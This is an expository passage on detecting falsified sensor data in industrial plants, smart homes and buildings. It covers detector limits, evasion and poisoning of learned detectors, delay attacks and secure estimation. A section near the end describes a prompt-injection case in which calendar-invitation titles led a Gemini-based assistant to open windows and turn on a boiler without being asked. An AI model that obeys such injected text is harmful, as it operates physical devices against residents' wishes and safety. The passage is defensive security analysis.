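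### When no detector can succeed

Some manipulation leaves nothing to detect. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when this happens. Write y(x, u, t) for the readings at time t of a process that starts in state x while an attacker applies the signal u. Part II of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* defines an attack as undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

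$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

The readings under attack are then identical to those of a process that is not under attack but started from a different initial state. No calculation on the readings can tell the two cases apart, whether it uses a chi-square test, CUSUM or a neural network.

Suppose a tank's outflow does not depend on its level. If the true level is 2.2 metres when the detector starts, and the sensor reads 0.2 metres too low from that moment on, every reading matches that of an accurate sensor in a tank that started at 2.0 metres. If the error appeared suddenly while the detector was running, the readings would visibly jump. An attacker who could also pump water into the tank unseen could avoid the jump by subtracting the resulting rise in level from the readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues demonstrated the reverse in a simulated water network,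 where the attacker stole water from a reservoir and altered the measurements to hide the loss.

Any undetectable attack must excite only the system's "zero dynamics", which are movements inside the process that leave every reading unchanged. An attacker who controls all the sensors can arrange this easily. An attacker who controls only some of them must find a change that the other sensors do not register, such as draining a tank that has no level sensor and affects no other measurement.

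The theorem assumes a linear process with fixed parameters. It also assumes an attacker who knows the full model and the true state at every moment, has unlimited computing power and can coordinate changes to several parts of the system. Few real attackers come close to this, and one with a slightly wrong model will leave traces. But noise and unknown disturbances can hide an attack in practice even if it is detectable in theory. An AID system has only one glucose sensor, and food is a large disturbance that it does not measure. Both make the attacker's task easier.

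Pasqualetti and colleagues also showed that a detector is much harder to evade when it uses the history of the readings and a model of how the process should move from each moment to the next. A detector that compares readings only from a single moment cannot detect an attack that changes only how the process moves.

If the readings from two sensors contradict each other, a detector can show that at least one is false but may not be able to show which. This limits what the system can safely do next, since switching to the wrong sensor would make things worse.

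### Stuxnet, replay and the secret test signal

An attacker needs much less knowledge to replay recorded sensor readings than to carry out the attacks in that theorem. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of replay. According to Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist who analysed the code, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and looped them to the operators' screens and the monitoring software while it interfered with the centrifuges.

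A residual test can miss a replay attack because the old readings were genuine. If the plant was running steadily when they were recorded and is supposed to be running steadily now, they fit the model's predictions about as well as live readings would.

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, often called a watermark, to the controller's commands. The signal is different at every step, and only the controller and the detector know it. The detector can check the sensor readings for a response to the current signal, which a recording lacks because it contains the response to an old one.

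A simple model illustrates the effect. Let x be the distance of the process from its setpoint, u the ordinary command, w the secret signal and v the random disturbances:

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + c\,\big(u(k) + w(k)\big) + v(k)$$

Assume that the sensor measures x exactly and that the ordinary command is proportional to the reading. With live readings, the detector can account for everything except v, so the residual has the variance of v, written σ². During a replay, the readings contain the old signal w′ while the detector's prediction contains the new one. The residual becomes c(w′ − w) plus an old disturbance. If the secret signal has variance s², the variance of the residual rises to

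$$\sigma^2 + 2c^2s^2$$

The signal also disturbs the process. In the same model, it multiplies the variance of x by 1 + c²s²/σ². For a replay to double the variance of the residual, c²s² must be half of σ². The variance of x is then 50% higher even when there is no attack, which makes control about 22% less precise in terms of standard deviation.

Even then, the detector needs many readings to establish that the alarm rate has changed, because doubling the variance raises the share of readings that set off the 5% chi-square test to only about 17%. A weaker signal would disturb the process less but require more readings.

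The test signal also cannot reveal a bias added to live readings, because those readings still contain the correct response to it. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved this more generally for their all-knowing attacker. In a linear system, the responses to the test signal and to the attack add together, so an attack that was undetectable without the signal remains undetectable with it, even if the attacker does not know the signal.

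The method is more practical for some processes than for others. A heating controller can vary a valve's position slightly with little harm beyond wear. Random variation in insulin doses is harder to justify, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and a meal would probably mask the response to any variation small enough to be safe.

### Detection without a model

A controller trained by trial and error may have no model that predicts the next reading, and therefore no ordinary residual to test. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) proposes using what the controller has learned about rewards instead. The paper considers an attacker who first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then takes control of the process and sends the controller invented readings.

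The controller has learned an estimate Q̂(x, u) of the total reward it can expect after taking action u in state x. It also has V̂(x), the estimate for the best action in that state. If the next state is x′, the immediate reward is r and γ is the discount factor, the detector calculates

$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma\,\hat{V}(x')$$

With genuine readings, d averages close to zero for each state-action pair. False readings generated with slightly wrong probabilities shift this average. The detector raises an alarm when any average exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper limit on the error in Q̂.

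Rani and Franceschetti prove that this detector is reliable in the long run, with no false alarms, if and only if

$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2\,(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon$$

Here Φ_min is the smallest shift in expected value, over all states and actions, that the attacker's mistakes cause, and ν is the share of time the attacker is active. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, a constant attack must cause a shift of more than 1.9 reward units. An attacker who is active only half the time is harder to detect, so the shift must exceed 3.8.

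They call this condition an "information advantage", because the controller must know its environment better than the attacker does. An attacker who watches for longer makes smaller mistakes. Rani and Franceschetti show that the controller's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, whatever detection method it uses. Encrypting the readings therefore helps with detection by making it harder for an attacker to learn by eavesdropping, although encryption cannot protect against a sensor that is itself deceived.

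For their own detector, the required learning time is proportional to

$$t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where t_b is how long the attacker has watched. The fraction matters a great deal in practice. It is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their simulations, and about 4 million for γ = 0.99. With a reading every five minutes, a discount factor of 0.4 gives almost no weight to anything more than half an hour away, but insulin can act for six hours. A realistic insulin controller would need a factor much closer to 1.

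The simulations used a random walk with 11 positions. Over 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theory predicts. But the guarantee applies as the record of the attack grows without limit, and a patient or a chemical reactor may come to harm long before then. The method has not yet been extended to continuous processes and deep neural networks.

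### Learned detectors and the SWaT scores

Factories have hundreds of related measurements, and writing a physical model for all of them is slow. Many researchers therefore train a neural network on records of normal operation. A common design, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. Because it is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct unusual combinations badly. The reconstruction error replaces the residual, and the designer chooses a threshold using normal data held out from training. Other designs predict the next readings, often with an LSTM (a network with a memory of earlier inputs) or a convolutional network (which detects local patterns).

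SWaT became the standard test for these detectors. Its operators published 11 days of readings taken every second, covering seven days of normal operation and four days that include staged attacks. Researchers have reported very high scores on it, partly because of how they calculate them.

Under a widespread convention called point adjustment, a detector that raises an alarm at any moment during an attack gets credit for every reading in that attack. Suppose a useless detector flags 1% of all readings at random, and an attack lasts ten minutes, or 600 readings. The chance that it flags at least one of them is

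$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

so it almost always gets credit for all 600. Attacks make up about 12% of the readings on the four attack days. If they all lasted ten minutes, the random detector would appear to find 99.8% of the attack readings, and about 93% of its alarms would appear correct. Without the adjustment, it would find 1% of them and 12% of its alarms would be correct. Siwon Kim and colleagues made this criticism in 2022, and showed that random scores could outrank published detectors.

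The convention has a reasonable motive, since one alarm per attack may be all an operator needs. But an alarm in the last second of an attack counts the same as one in the first, and safety depends on whether the alarm comes in time. A more useful report would give the delay before the first alarm and the number of false alarms per week.

### Evading a learned detector

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, looked for ways to hide an attack from these detectors. Replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker could alter at least 95% of the measurements. With fewer, the replayed readings no longer fitted the live ones, and the number of alarms rose. This is encouraging for large plants, but much less so for an insulin system with a single glucose sensor.

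They then designed attacks that learned how the measurements normally relate to each other and adjusted a smaller set of readings to match. These attacks worked on a real testbed. They worked against autoencoders, LSTMs and convolutional networks, so a manufacturer gains little by keeping the type of network secret.

Detectors can also check a signal's noise. Every physical sensor adds its own small random errors, which a forged signal may lack. A bibliography maintained by CPS-VO, a research network for cyber-physical systems, summarises a detector that uses machine learning to recognise a sensor from features of the noise in the residual. In tests on SWaT and a water distribution testbed, it identified many of the sensors with over 90% accuracy and detected attacks designed to evade statistical tests. An error rate near 10% would still cause constant false alarms if the detector acted on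 every result. The method would probably also miss a bias added to the genuine signal, because the noise would remain.

For glucose data, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, asked whether a detector should train on every patient. They used the attack on a glucose predictor described earlier and extended it to 12 people. For each moment, they calculated a risk

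$$R_t = S_t\,(y_t - \tilde{y}_t)^2$$

where y is the forecast without the attack and ỹ the forecast with it. The weight S depends on how dangerous the mistake is. It is 64 if low glucose appears high, 32 if normal glucose appears high, and only 2 if normal glucose appears low. An attack that moves a forecast from 90 to 210 mg/dL therefore scores 32 × 120², or about 461,000.

The researchers grouped the 12 patients by their risk over time, which separated three less vulnerable patients from nine more vulnerable ones. Less vulnerable patients tended to have more normal readings. The researchers then trained three kinds of detector on data from only the three less vulnerable patients and compared the results with training on all 12. Recall is the share of false readings that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

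| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (compares a reading with similar past ones) | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class SVM (draws a boundary around normal data) | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN (neural network) | None, already 100% | Little change |

MAD-GAN kept its perfect recall with 75% less training data. Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the gains to excluding the more vulnerable patients' records, which contain high and low readings. A detector trained on these readings learns to accept extreme values, including those inserted by an attacker.

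If the same explanation holds, a detector trained only on steadier patients might repeatedly flag the many genuine extremes of patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The study does not report false alarms for each patient. The attack used only high values, so the perfect recall doesn't mean that MAD-GAN would detect a slow drift of a few milligrams at a time. Elnawawy and colleagues chose the weights without help from clinicians and tested only one attack method.

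*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026), a factory study from the following year, gave the attacker more freedom to adapt. It used reinforcement learning to train software that disrupts a liquid-mixing process while avoiding neural-network detectors. The software delays selected messages between the controller and the equipment without falsifying any values, so information that was true when sent is out of date when it arrives. The researchers trained the software in simulation and then tested it on industrial hardware.

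The attack reduced the detectors' recall by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about them, by 29% to 69% when the attacker had partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% when the attacker had full knowledge. In that last case, one detector found about one malicious sample in 2,000.

Avoiding detection limited the damage. The cautious version of the attack pushed the process about 3% away from its setpoints, while a more aggressive version reached 9% but was easier to detect. A 3% error could spoil a product or wear out a valve without creating an immediate hazard. Pasikhani and colleagues tested only detectors built on neural networks, not those that check readings against physical rules, such as the rule that a tank must fill when more water enters than leaves. They also describe how to use the trained attacker in training to make the detectors more robust.

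### Poisoned retraining

Plants change as pumps wear and operators adjust their routines, so a learned detector needs retraining or it will produce more false alarms. If the new training data come from the running plant, an attacker can influence what the detector classifies as normal.

Suppose a detector accepts any reading of a tank's level within 0.1 metres of an average, which starts at 2 metres. Each retraining moves the average a fifth of the way towards the recent readings. If an attacker keeps the reading 0.1 metres above the current average, the average and the accepted range rise by 0.02 metres each time. After 25 retrainings, the detector treats a reading of 2.5 metres as typical, and it has never raised an alarm.

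Studies reached different results on whether poisoning works against real detectors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in that data, and suggested that detectors of physical processes might be more robust than image classifiers or malware detectors. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported two new poisoning methods that caused detectors to miss attacks they should have found, on both synthetic and real industrial data. The earlier resistance therefore can't be assumed to hold for such detectors in general.

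An operator can make slow poisoning harder by keeping the original detector running beside the retrained one. In the tank example, the original would flag any reading above 2.1 metres, a level the attacker's false readings would exceed after the first round of retraining. It would also flag legitimate readings if the operators had raised the setpoint to 2.3 metres, so someone would have to check the tank before approving the retrained detector.

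## Connected buildings and language-model agents

Engineers who build a tank's control loop can list its sensors and valves, and a detector can use that list. In a connected home or office, however, people add devices and rules one at a time, often from different companies. These devices affect each other through the air, light and heat of the rooms they share. Without a model of the resulting loop, nobody can predict what a false reading will set off.

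### One false reading and an open window

Most home automation runs on rules with a trigger, an optional condition and an action. For example, a rule might turn on the camera (action) when the front door unlocks (trigger) if nobody is home (condition). Sensors report events, such as a door opening or a temperature passing a threshold, and a hub or cloud service runs the matching rules.

Suppose a bedroom has two rules. One opens a motorised window when the temperature rises above 26 °C, and the other turns off the radiator when the window opens. On a winter night the room is at 20 °C, it is freezing outside, and the temperature sensor reads 27 °C for one minute. The window opens, its contact sensor correctly reports this, and the radiator goes off. The room then cools towards the outdoor temperature:

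$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here T₀ is the starting temperature and τ measures how slowly the room loses heat. If τ is 2 hours with the window open, the room falls to 12 °C after an hour and 7 °C after two. With the window shut and a τ of 30 hours, it would still be almost 19 °C after two hours without heating.

An ordinary thermostat would have turned the heating down for that minute and then recovered. The window rule acts once, when the reading crosses the threshold, so the window stays open after the error ends, until another rule or a person closes it.

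Only the first event in this chain is false. The window did open, so a system that checks whether it opened will find nothing wrong.

### When a chain becomes life-critical

A healthy adult who wakes up cold can shut the window, but an infant or a frail older person may be unable to. As with the overflowing tank, a chain is life-critical if serious harm can occur before anyone notices and acts.

An automation rule can spoil stored medicine without putting anyone in danger at the time. Insulin spoils if it freezes or gets too warm, and a rule that cuts power to a refrigerator for a few hours may ruin it without leaving a visible sign.

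Home oxygen concentrators, which extract oxygen from room air, usually run on mains power. One of the test homes described below had a rule that turned off an outlet if its load exceeded 2,500 watts and no motion sensor detected anyone. This rule is sensible for a forgotten heater, but a sleeping patient hardly moves. If a concentrator shared the outlet with a heater, the rule could cut off the patient's oxygen even if every sensor reading were correct. This example is hypothetical, and a working power-failure alarm and a backup cylinder would make the patient much less vulnerable.

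A smoke or gas alarm can set off a chain of actions when other devices respond to it. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one app that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Together they lock the door during a fire. Many smart locks still open by hand from inside, but the locked door would delay a rescuer outside. If a gas alarm switches on an ordinary extractor fan, a spark from the fan could cause an explosion.

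### Searching for chains in advance

*On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) presents IoTMon, a program that finds chains of apps in which one can trigger the next through the physical environment. It analyzes apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. IoTMon extracts each app's triggers and actions from its code and uses the app's description to identify the physical channels involved, such as temperature, smoke or light. It then links two apps if one can change what triggers the other.

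The researchers examined 185 official apps, 135 of which had rules the program could use. The program found 162 distinct chains, most often linked by temperature.

To rank the chains, IoTMon represents each one as a point p, with one coordinate per channel. It groups the behaviour of single, trusted apps into clusters with centres cᵢ and radii Rᵢ. A chain inside any cluster scores zero, and the others score

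$$\text{risk} = \min_i\big(|p - c_i| - R_i\big)$$

This measures how unusual a chain is, not how dangerous it is. The program flagged 48 chains, and the researchers judged 37 of them (77%) to be risky. When they gave the channels random numerical values instead of chosen ones, the program flagged 79 chains, of which only 27 (34%) were risky. Neither result measures how many dangerous chains the program missed.

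They then tried two chains on real devices. In one, a heater left on for about 35 minutes triggered an app that opened a window. They present this as a danger in an infant's room. In the other, a toaster ran for 16 minutes and set off a smoke detector, which caused a fire-alarm app to unlock the door. An intruder who could control the toaster but not the lock could use this to get in.

Ding and Hu suggest adding conditions to risky rules, such as requiring someone to be home before the window opens. This condition would protect an empty house from burglars but would not protect the infant, who is at home.

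A link that exists in code may also be too weak to matter. For example, a bedside lamp gives off heat, but rarely enough to trigger a rule that opens a window. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* therefore models the size of each effect, covering 24 actuator commands and six physical channels. A sensor in the model responds only if the change reaches its sensitivity threshold.

*TAPFixer* (2024), a tool for finding and repairing faulty home automation rules, distinguishes immediate channels from "tardy" ones such as temperature. An effect through a tardy channel may take half an hour to appear, and a resident who finds the window open may not connect it with the heater. The tool also distinguishes an action that triggers another rule from one that only changes whether the other rule's condition holds.

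### Events that arrive late

An attack on a home can work by delaying true messages, as the factory attack in *Baiting AI* does. Chi, Fu and colleagues tested such attacks in two apartments (*Delay Wreaks Havoc on Your Smart Home*, 2022).

One of their test homes had a fire rule and a leak rule on different platforms. The fire rule turned on a sprinkler when a sensor detected smoke and the resident was away. The leak rule closed the water valve when a sensor detected a leak and there was no smoke. If an attacker delays the smoke message only to the leak rule's platform, the sprinkler starts and its water sets off the leak sensor. That platform has no report of smoke, so it shuts off the water during the fire.

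Encryption does not prevent this, because a secure connection protects the content and order of its messages but does not guarantee when they arrive. It also cannot preserve the order of messages sent over different connections. In an online survey of 85 homes by Chi and colleagues, 62.4% used more than one automation platform, 20% used one platform with several connection paths, and 17.6% used one platform with a single path.

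Many devices exchange routine messages with their server to confirm that the connection still works. If a device sends one after K seconds of silence and waits W seconds for a reply, the longest delay that avoids a disconnection lies between

$$W \quad\text{and}\quad K + W$$

depending on when the event occurs. For one hub in the study, this came to between 16 and 47 seconds. The researchers delayed commands to a camera by 2 to 10 minutes, and one platform had no fixed upper limit.

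The experiments took place in two occupied homes with 55 devices and 36 rules. A small computer on each home network stood in for a device that an attacker had taken over. It inferred the rules from patterns in the encrypted traffic and delayed selected messages. The researchers recorded what 11 pairs of rules did on a day without delays, then repeated that day's activities with delays, and confirmed all seven types of attack.

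One attack created a loop from two lighting rules. The first turned the living-room light on when the room was dark and the resident was home, and the second turned it off when the room was bright and nobody was moving. If the report of the resident's movement arrived late, the light's brightness triggered the second rule, the darkness then triggered the first, and the cycle repeated.

In these tests, the residents triggered the rules by following instructions, and smart switches stood in for the sprinkler and water valve. Chi and colleagues concluded from a further week of data that an attacker would have enough opportunities in daily life. But the two homes had only three residents, all graduate students, and the attacker needed access to the network traffic.

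*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) notes that Wi-Fi jamming could produce many of the same effects as delay attacks, which makes these attacks a form of denial of service. If so, a system that responds safely to lost messages would also resist many delays. However, jamming is easier to notice because it can trigger disconnection alarms that a carefully timed delay avoids.

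A hub can defend against delayed events by timestamping them and rejecting old ones, but discarding a late smoke alarm would make matters worse. A safer design would accept late alarms and apply the time limit only to reports that conditions are safe. In the sprinkler example, the second platform would need a recent report of no smoke before it could close the valve.

### Checking an event against the room

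*Checking is Believing* (2018) describes three ways to verify a reported event: check it again locally, compare it with nearby sensors, or compare it with a physical model. For the false 27 °C reading, the hub could take another reading, compare the first with the hall thermostat's, or calculate whether the radiator could have warmed the room by 7 °C in a minute. Any of these might have stopped the window from opening.

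The best-documented system for checking reported events is Peeves, which Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) introduced in *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes*. It uses nearby sensors to detect an event's physical effects. A closing door, for example, changes the light, shakes the wall and alters the air pressure. Peeves learns which sensors respond to each event and when, and a classifier decides whether the measurements fit the report.

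The researchers tested it for two weeks in an office used by four people, with 48 sensors and 22 types of event. It separated genuine from false reports perfectly for nine of the types. The table gives results for some of the 22 types, with the classifier set to detect 99.9% of false reports sent at random times.

| Reported event | Genuine events tested | Genuine events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 0 |
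| Fridge opened | 28 | 0 |
| Radiator turned on | 19 | 1 |
| Window opened | 24 | 1 |
| Window closed | 24 | 8 |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 15 |
| Radiator turned off | 21 | 21 |

Peeves did badly on some of the events that matter most for heating. A radiator cools slowly, so turning it off has little measurable effect in the first few seconds. If a rule turned the heating back on when the window closed, and the hub ignored every report that Peeves rejected, the heating would stay off after a third of genuine closings.

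The zeros need care as well. If a system rejects none of n genuine events, the highest rejection rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 1.7% for the door but about 10% for the fridge.

An attacker who can watch the sensors can time a false report to improve its chance of going undetected. Birnbach and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a false report would pass, with Peeves set to detect 99% of randomly timed false reports. Timed this way, false reports of a closed window succeeded 31% of the time, after a median wait of about 18 minutes. For an opened window, waiting raised the success rate only to 4%, because most of the evidence appears after the event.

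Peeves assumes that the event sensors report correctly during training and that nobody tampers with the sensors it uses for checking. It also does not look for masking, in which an attacker suppresses the report of a real event. *Haunted house*, a later article using an office test of the same size, covers masking and an attacker who can alter live sensor data. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, by Ozmen, Song and colleagues, presents attacks that evade recent verification systems, along with defences.

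### Learned heating and cooling

Operators of large buildings can replace many separate rules with one learned controller, which at least gives them a single place to set limits. An early example is the data-centre cooling system that Google put in direct control in 2018. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that its neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the actions expected to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

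Google's AI cooling system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' constraints. The local control system checked them again on arrival. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some energy savings. The reported improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months.

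Gasparik and colleagues do not report how the system performed with false readings, and some of its safeguards would help more than others. Suppose the operators set a limit of 27 °C for the air entering the servers, and a sensor reads 3 °C too low. When the air is at 29 °C, the sensor reads 26 °C, which passes both checks if they use that sensor. A minimum fan speed of 40% would still work, because it restricts the command regardless of the temperature reading.

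The confidence filter has a similar weakness. If a sensor reads 26 °C when the true temperature is 29 °C, the networks may be confident in an action that suits 26 °C but is wrong for 29 °C, because 26 °C is an ordinary reading in a data centre. Conventional rules that use the same sensor would also make the wrong decision, so switching back to them would not be enough.

### False data and injected instructions

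A language model generates text in response to text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools, so that some of its output becomes commands to open a window or change a thermostat, for example. The agent may read emails, calendar entries and device names as well as sensor values.

Write I for the instructions the agent should follow, D for the data it reads, and π for the rule by which it chooses an action a:

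$$a = \pi(I, D)$$

A false measurement changes the data a language-model agent acts on, so the agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing, as a thermostat would. In an injection attack, someone places text in the data that the model treats as part of its instructions. Conventional controllers don't have this weakness, because they use a temperature reading only as a number. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has to infer which is which.

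| | False measurement | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A sensor reports 35 °C in a cool room | A calendar title tells the agent to open a window |
| Actions an attacker can cause | Those the agent would take at 35 °C | Potentially any that its tools allow |
| Effect of a second temperature sensor | Reveals the disagreement | None |
| Effect of accepting only numbers from the sensor | None | Blocks text from that source, but not from calendars or emails |

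Text can also contain false data without any commands. The message "the bedroom is at 35 °C" might lead an agent to open the window, and "the temperature sensor is broken" might lead it to ignore a correct reading. A filter that checks only for commands could miss both.

### Calendar invitations that operated a home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated prompt injection against assistants based on Gemini, Google's family of language models. They sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant, which read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. As instructed, the assistant waited until the user typed a common reply such as "thanks", then opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights without the user having asked for it.

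To guard against such chains, the assistant used separate agents for the calendar and the home devices, and only a central model could start either of them. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, including the injected text, so the attacker could reach the home devices through the central model.

The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, most of which did not involve home devices, using only their own accounts and surroundings. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. To estimate likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3. Most attacks scored 3 for needing only standard equipment, 3 for being possible at any time and 3 for taking less than a day to prepare. They scored 2 for the expertise needed, 2 for needing the user's email address and 2 for relying on a routine user action:

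$$\frac{3+3+3+2+2+2}{6} = 2.5$$

Any value of 2.4 or more counted as "very likely". The rating describes how easy an attack is to attempt, because none of the six scores measures how often criminals try such attacks or how often an attempt succeeds. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses another attack from the same study, notes that activation is not guaranteed, because the assistant must first retrieve the poisoned calendar entry.

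Nassi and colleagues assumed a typical household in their severity ratings. They rated opening the windows as a severe safety risk, because a burglar could get in, and turning on the boiler as only a moderate one. An apparently minor command could do much more harm in a home with an infant or a patient who depends on powered equipment.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded in June that it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect injected instructions, and that it had validated these measures through internal testing. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on its products. Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

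The study shows that outside text could make a widely available assistant operate household devices. Extending that result to an agent running a factory or a large building is conjecture, but such an agent might read maintenance requests, tenants' emails and contractors' notes, any of which could contain injected text. The damage would depend on which actuators the agent could command and which commands the local controllers would block.

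User confirmation would also work less well there. A resident who gets an unexpected request to open a window can refuse it. An agent managing a building overnight may have nobody to ask, and an operator who approves dozens of routine requests per shift may approve a harmful one out of habit. Blocking the agent from using actuators once it has read outside text would give stronger protection, but the agent then couldn't act on a tenant's emailed complaint that the office is too cold.

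## Independent sensors and separate protection systems

If a bedroom sensor falsely reads 27 °C, a second sensor would show that the two disagree, but not which one is right. A third sensor would allow a majority vote. Voting fails if most of the sensors are wrong, which can happen when they share a network, a power supply or a production line. In factories where a wrong reading could kill people, engineers therefore also install a protection system, separate equipment that stops the process when it reaches a hazard limit.

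### Three thermometers

Suppose three thermometers in a room read 20.0, 20.2 and 27.0 °C. Their average is 22.4 °C, and an attacker who controls the third thermometer can move that average as far as they like. The median, or middle value, is 20.2 °C, and it would still be 20.2 °C if the third thermometer read 90 °C.

With three sensors, one false reading cannot push the median outside the range of the two correct ones. If the false reading is the highest or lowest of the three, the median is one of the correct readings. If it falls between them, it becomes the median, but it is then close to the true value. Two false thermometers that both read 27 °C would defeat the method, because the median would be 27 °C whatever the third one read.

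With q false sensors, the median stays within the range of the correct readings if there are at least 2q + 1 sensors in total. Five sensors can tolerate two false ones, and seven can tolerate three.

### Sensors that measure different things

Few plants have several copies of every sensor, but many have sensors that measure related quantities. A tank's level now and a minute ago, for example, gives the net inflow, so a level sensor can check a flow meter. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many manipulated sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe the process by

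$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t)$$

Here x is the state, such as a tank's level and net inflow. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker's additions, e, can take any value for a manipulated sensor and are zero for the others.

A process is observable if the readings over several steps are enough to work out its state. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved that a program can always recover the true state with up to q manipulated sensors if and only if the process stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. If every sensor measures the same quantity directly, one sensor has to remain after 2q are removed, so the process again needs at least 2q + 1 sensors.

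The proof starts by supposing that the same readings fit two different states, each with at most q false sensors. Together, the two cases involve at most 2q false sensors. The remaining sensors are correct in both cases, so their readings fit both states. But if those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

Conversely, suppose that two states produce the same readings on all sensors outside some group of 2q. If the process is in one of these states, an attacker can make half of the group report what they would report in the other. The readings then fit the true state if that half is false, and the other state equally well if the remaining half is false, so no calculation can determine which state the process is in.

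The number of sensors alone does not determine how many manipulated sensors a system can tolerate. For example, a tank with a steady net inflow, two level sensors and two flow meters cannot tolerate even one, because if both level sensors are removed, the level cannot be calculated from the flow meters alone. If one level sensor reads 0.2 metres too high, both level readings are still consistent with the flow, so they do not show which sensor is wrong. A tank with three level sensors and one flow meter also has four sensors, but at least one level sensor remains after any two sensors are removed. That sensor gives the level directly and the inflow from changes in the level, so this tank can tolerate one manipulated sensor.

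Fawzi and colleagues also proved that no system can tolerate manipulation of half or more of its sensors, and that "almost all" systems can tolerate manipulation of fewer than half. "Almost all" is a technical term here, and it describes systems in which the entries of A and C are chosen at random, so that every sensor registers some trace of every quantity. The entries for a real plant are not random, and a flow meter may register nothing about the level, so engineers have to check their own plant.

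A better controller cannot raise the limit on how many manipulated sensors a system can tolerate. Fawzi and colleagues showed that if any controller can keep the process stable despite q manipulated sensors, the readings must contain enough information to recover the process's state.

These results assume an exact model, noise-free readings, and an attacker who controls the same set of sensors throughout the calculation. They hold even if the attacker knows everything about the system. A corrupted communication link counts as a manipulated sensor because the receiver cannot tell the difference.

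Later work has extended the theory to some nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same 2q condition for one class of them. Gootzen and Chong (2026), in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, treat another class, in which readings arrive at irregular intervals, and test their method on a model of a low-voltage power grid. If fewer than half the sensors are manipulated, the limit on the method's estimation error does not depend on what the attacker does.

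### Noise and computing time

Honest sensors also disagree slightly, which gives an attacker some room. Suppose two honest thermometers have independent random errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 °C, and the attacker makes the third read very high. The median is then always the higher of the two honest readings, which on average is too high by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.28\ \text{°C}$$

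Comparing readings over time can do better. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three noisy sensors, one of them manipulated. The program takes a pair of sensors, estimates the state with a Kalman filter and checks whether both sensors' readings fit that estimate over a long period. If they don't, it tries another pair. The pair that passes may include the manipulated sensor, but only if that sensor's false readings barely worsen the estimate.

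Mishra and colleagues proved that their method gives the best possible guarantee. The method's worst-case error is no larger than that of an estimator that knows which sensors are false but must rely on the least informative set of honest ones. The proof requires the noise in each sensor to be independent and the readings to cover a long enough period. In a fast process, harm could occur before that period ends.

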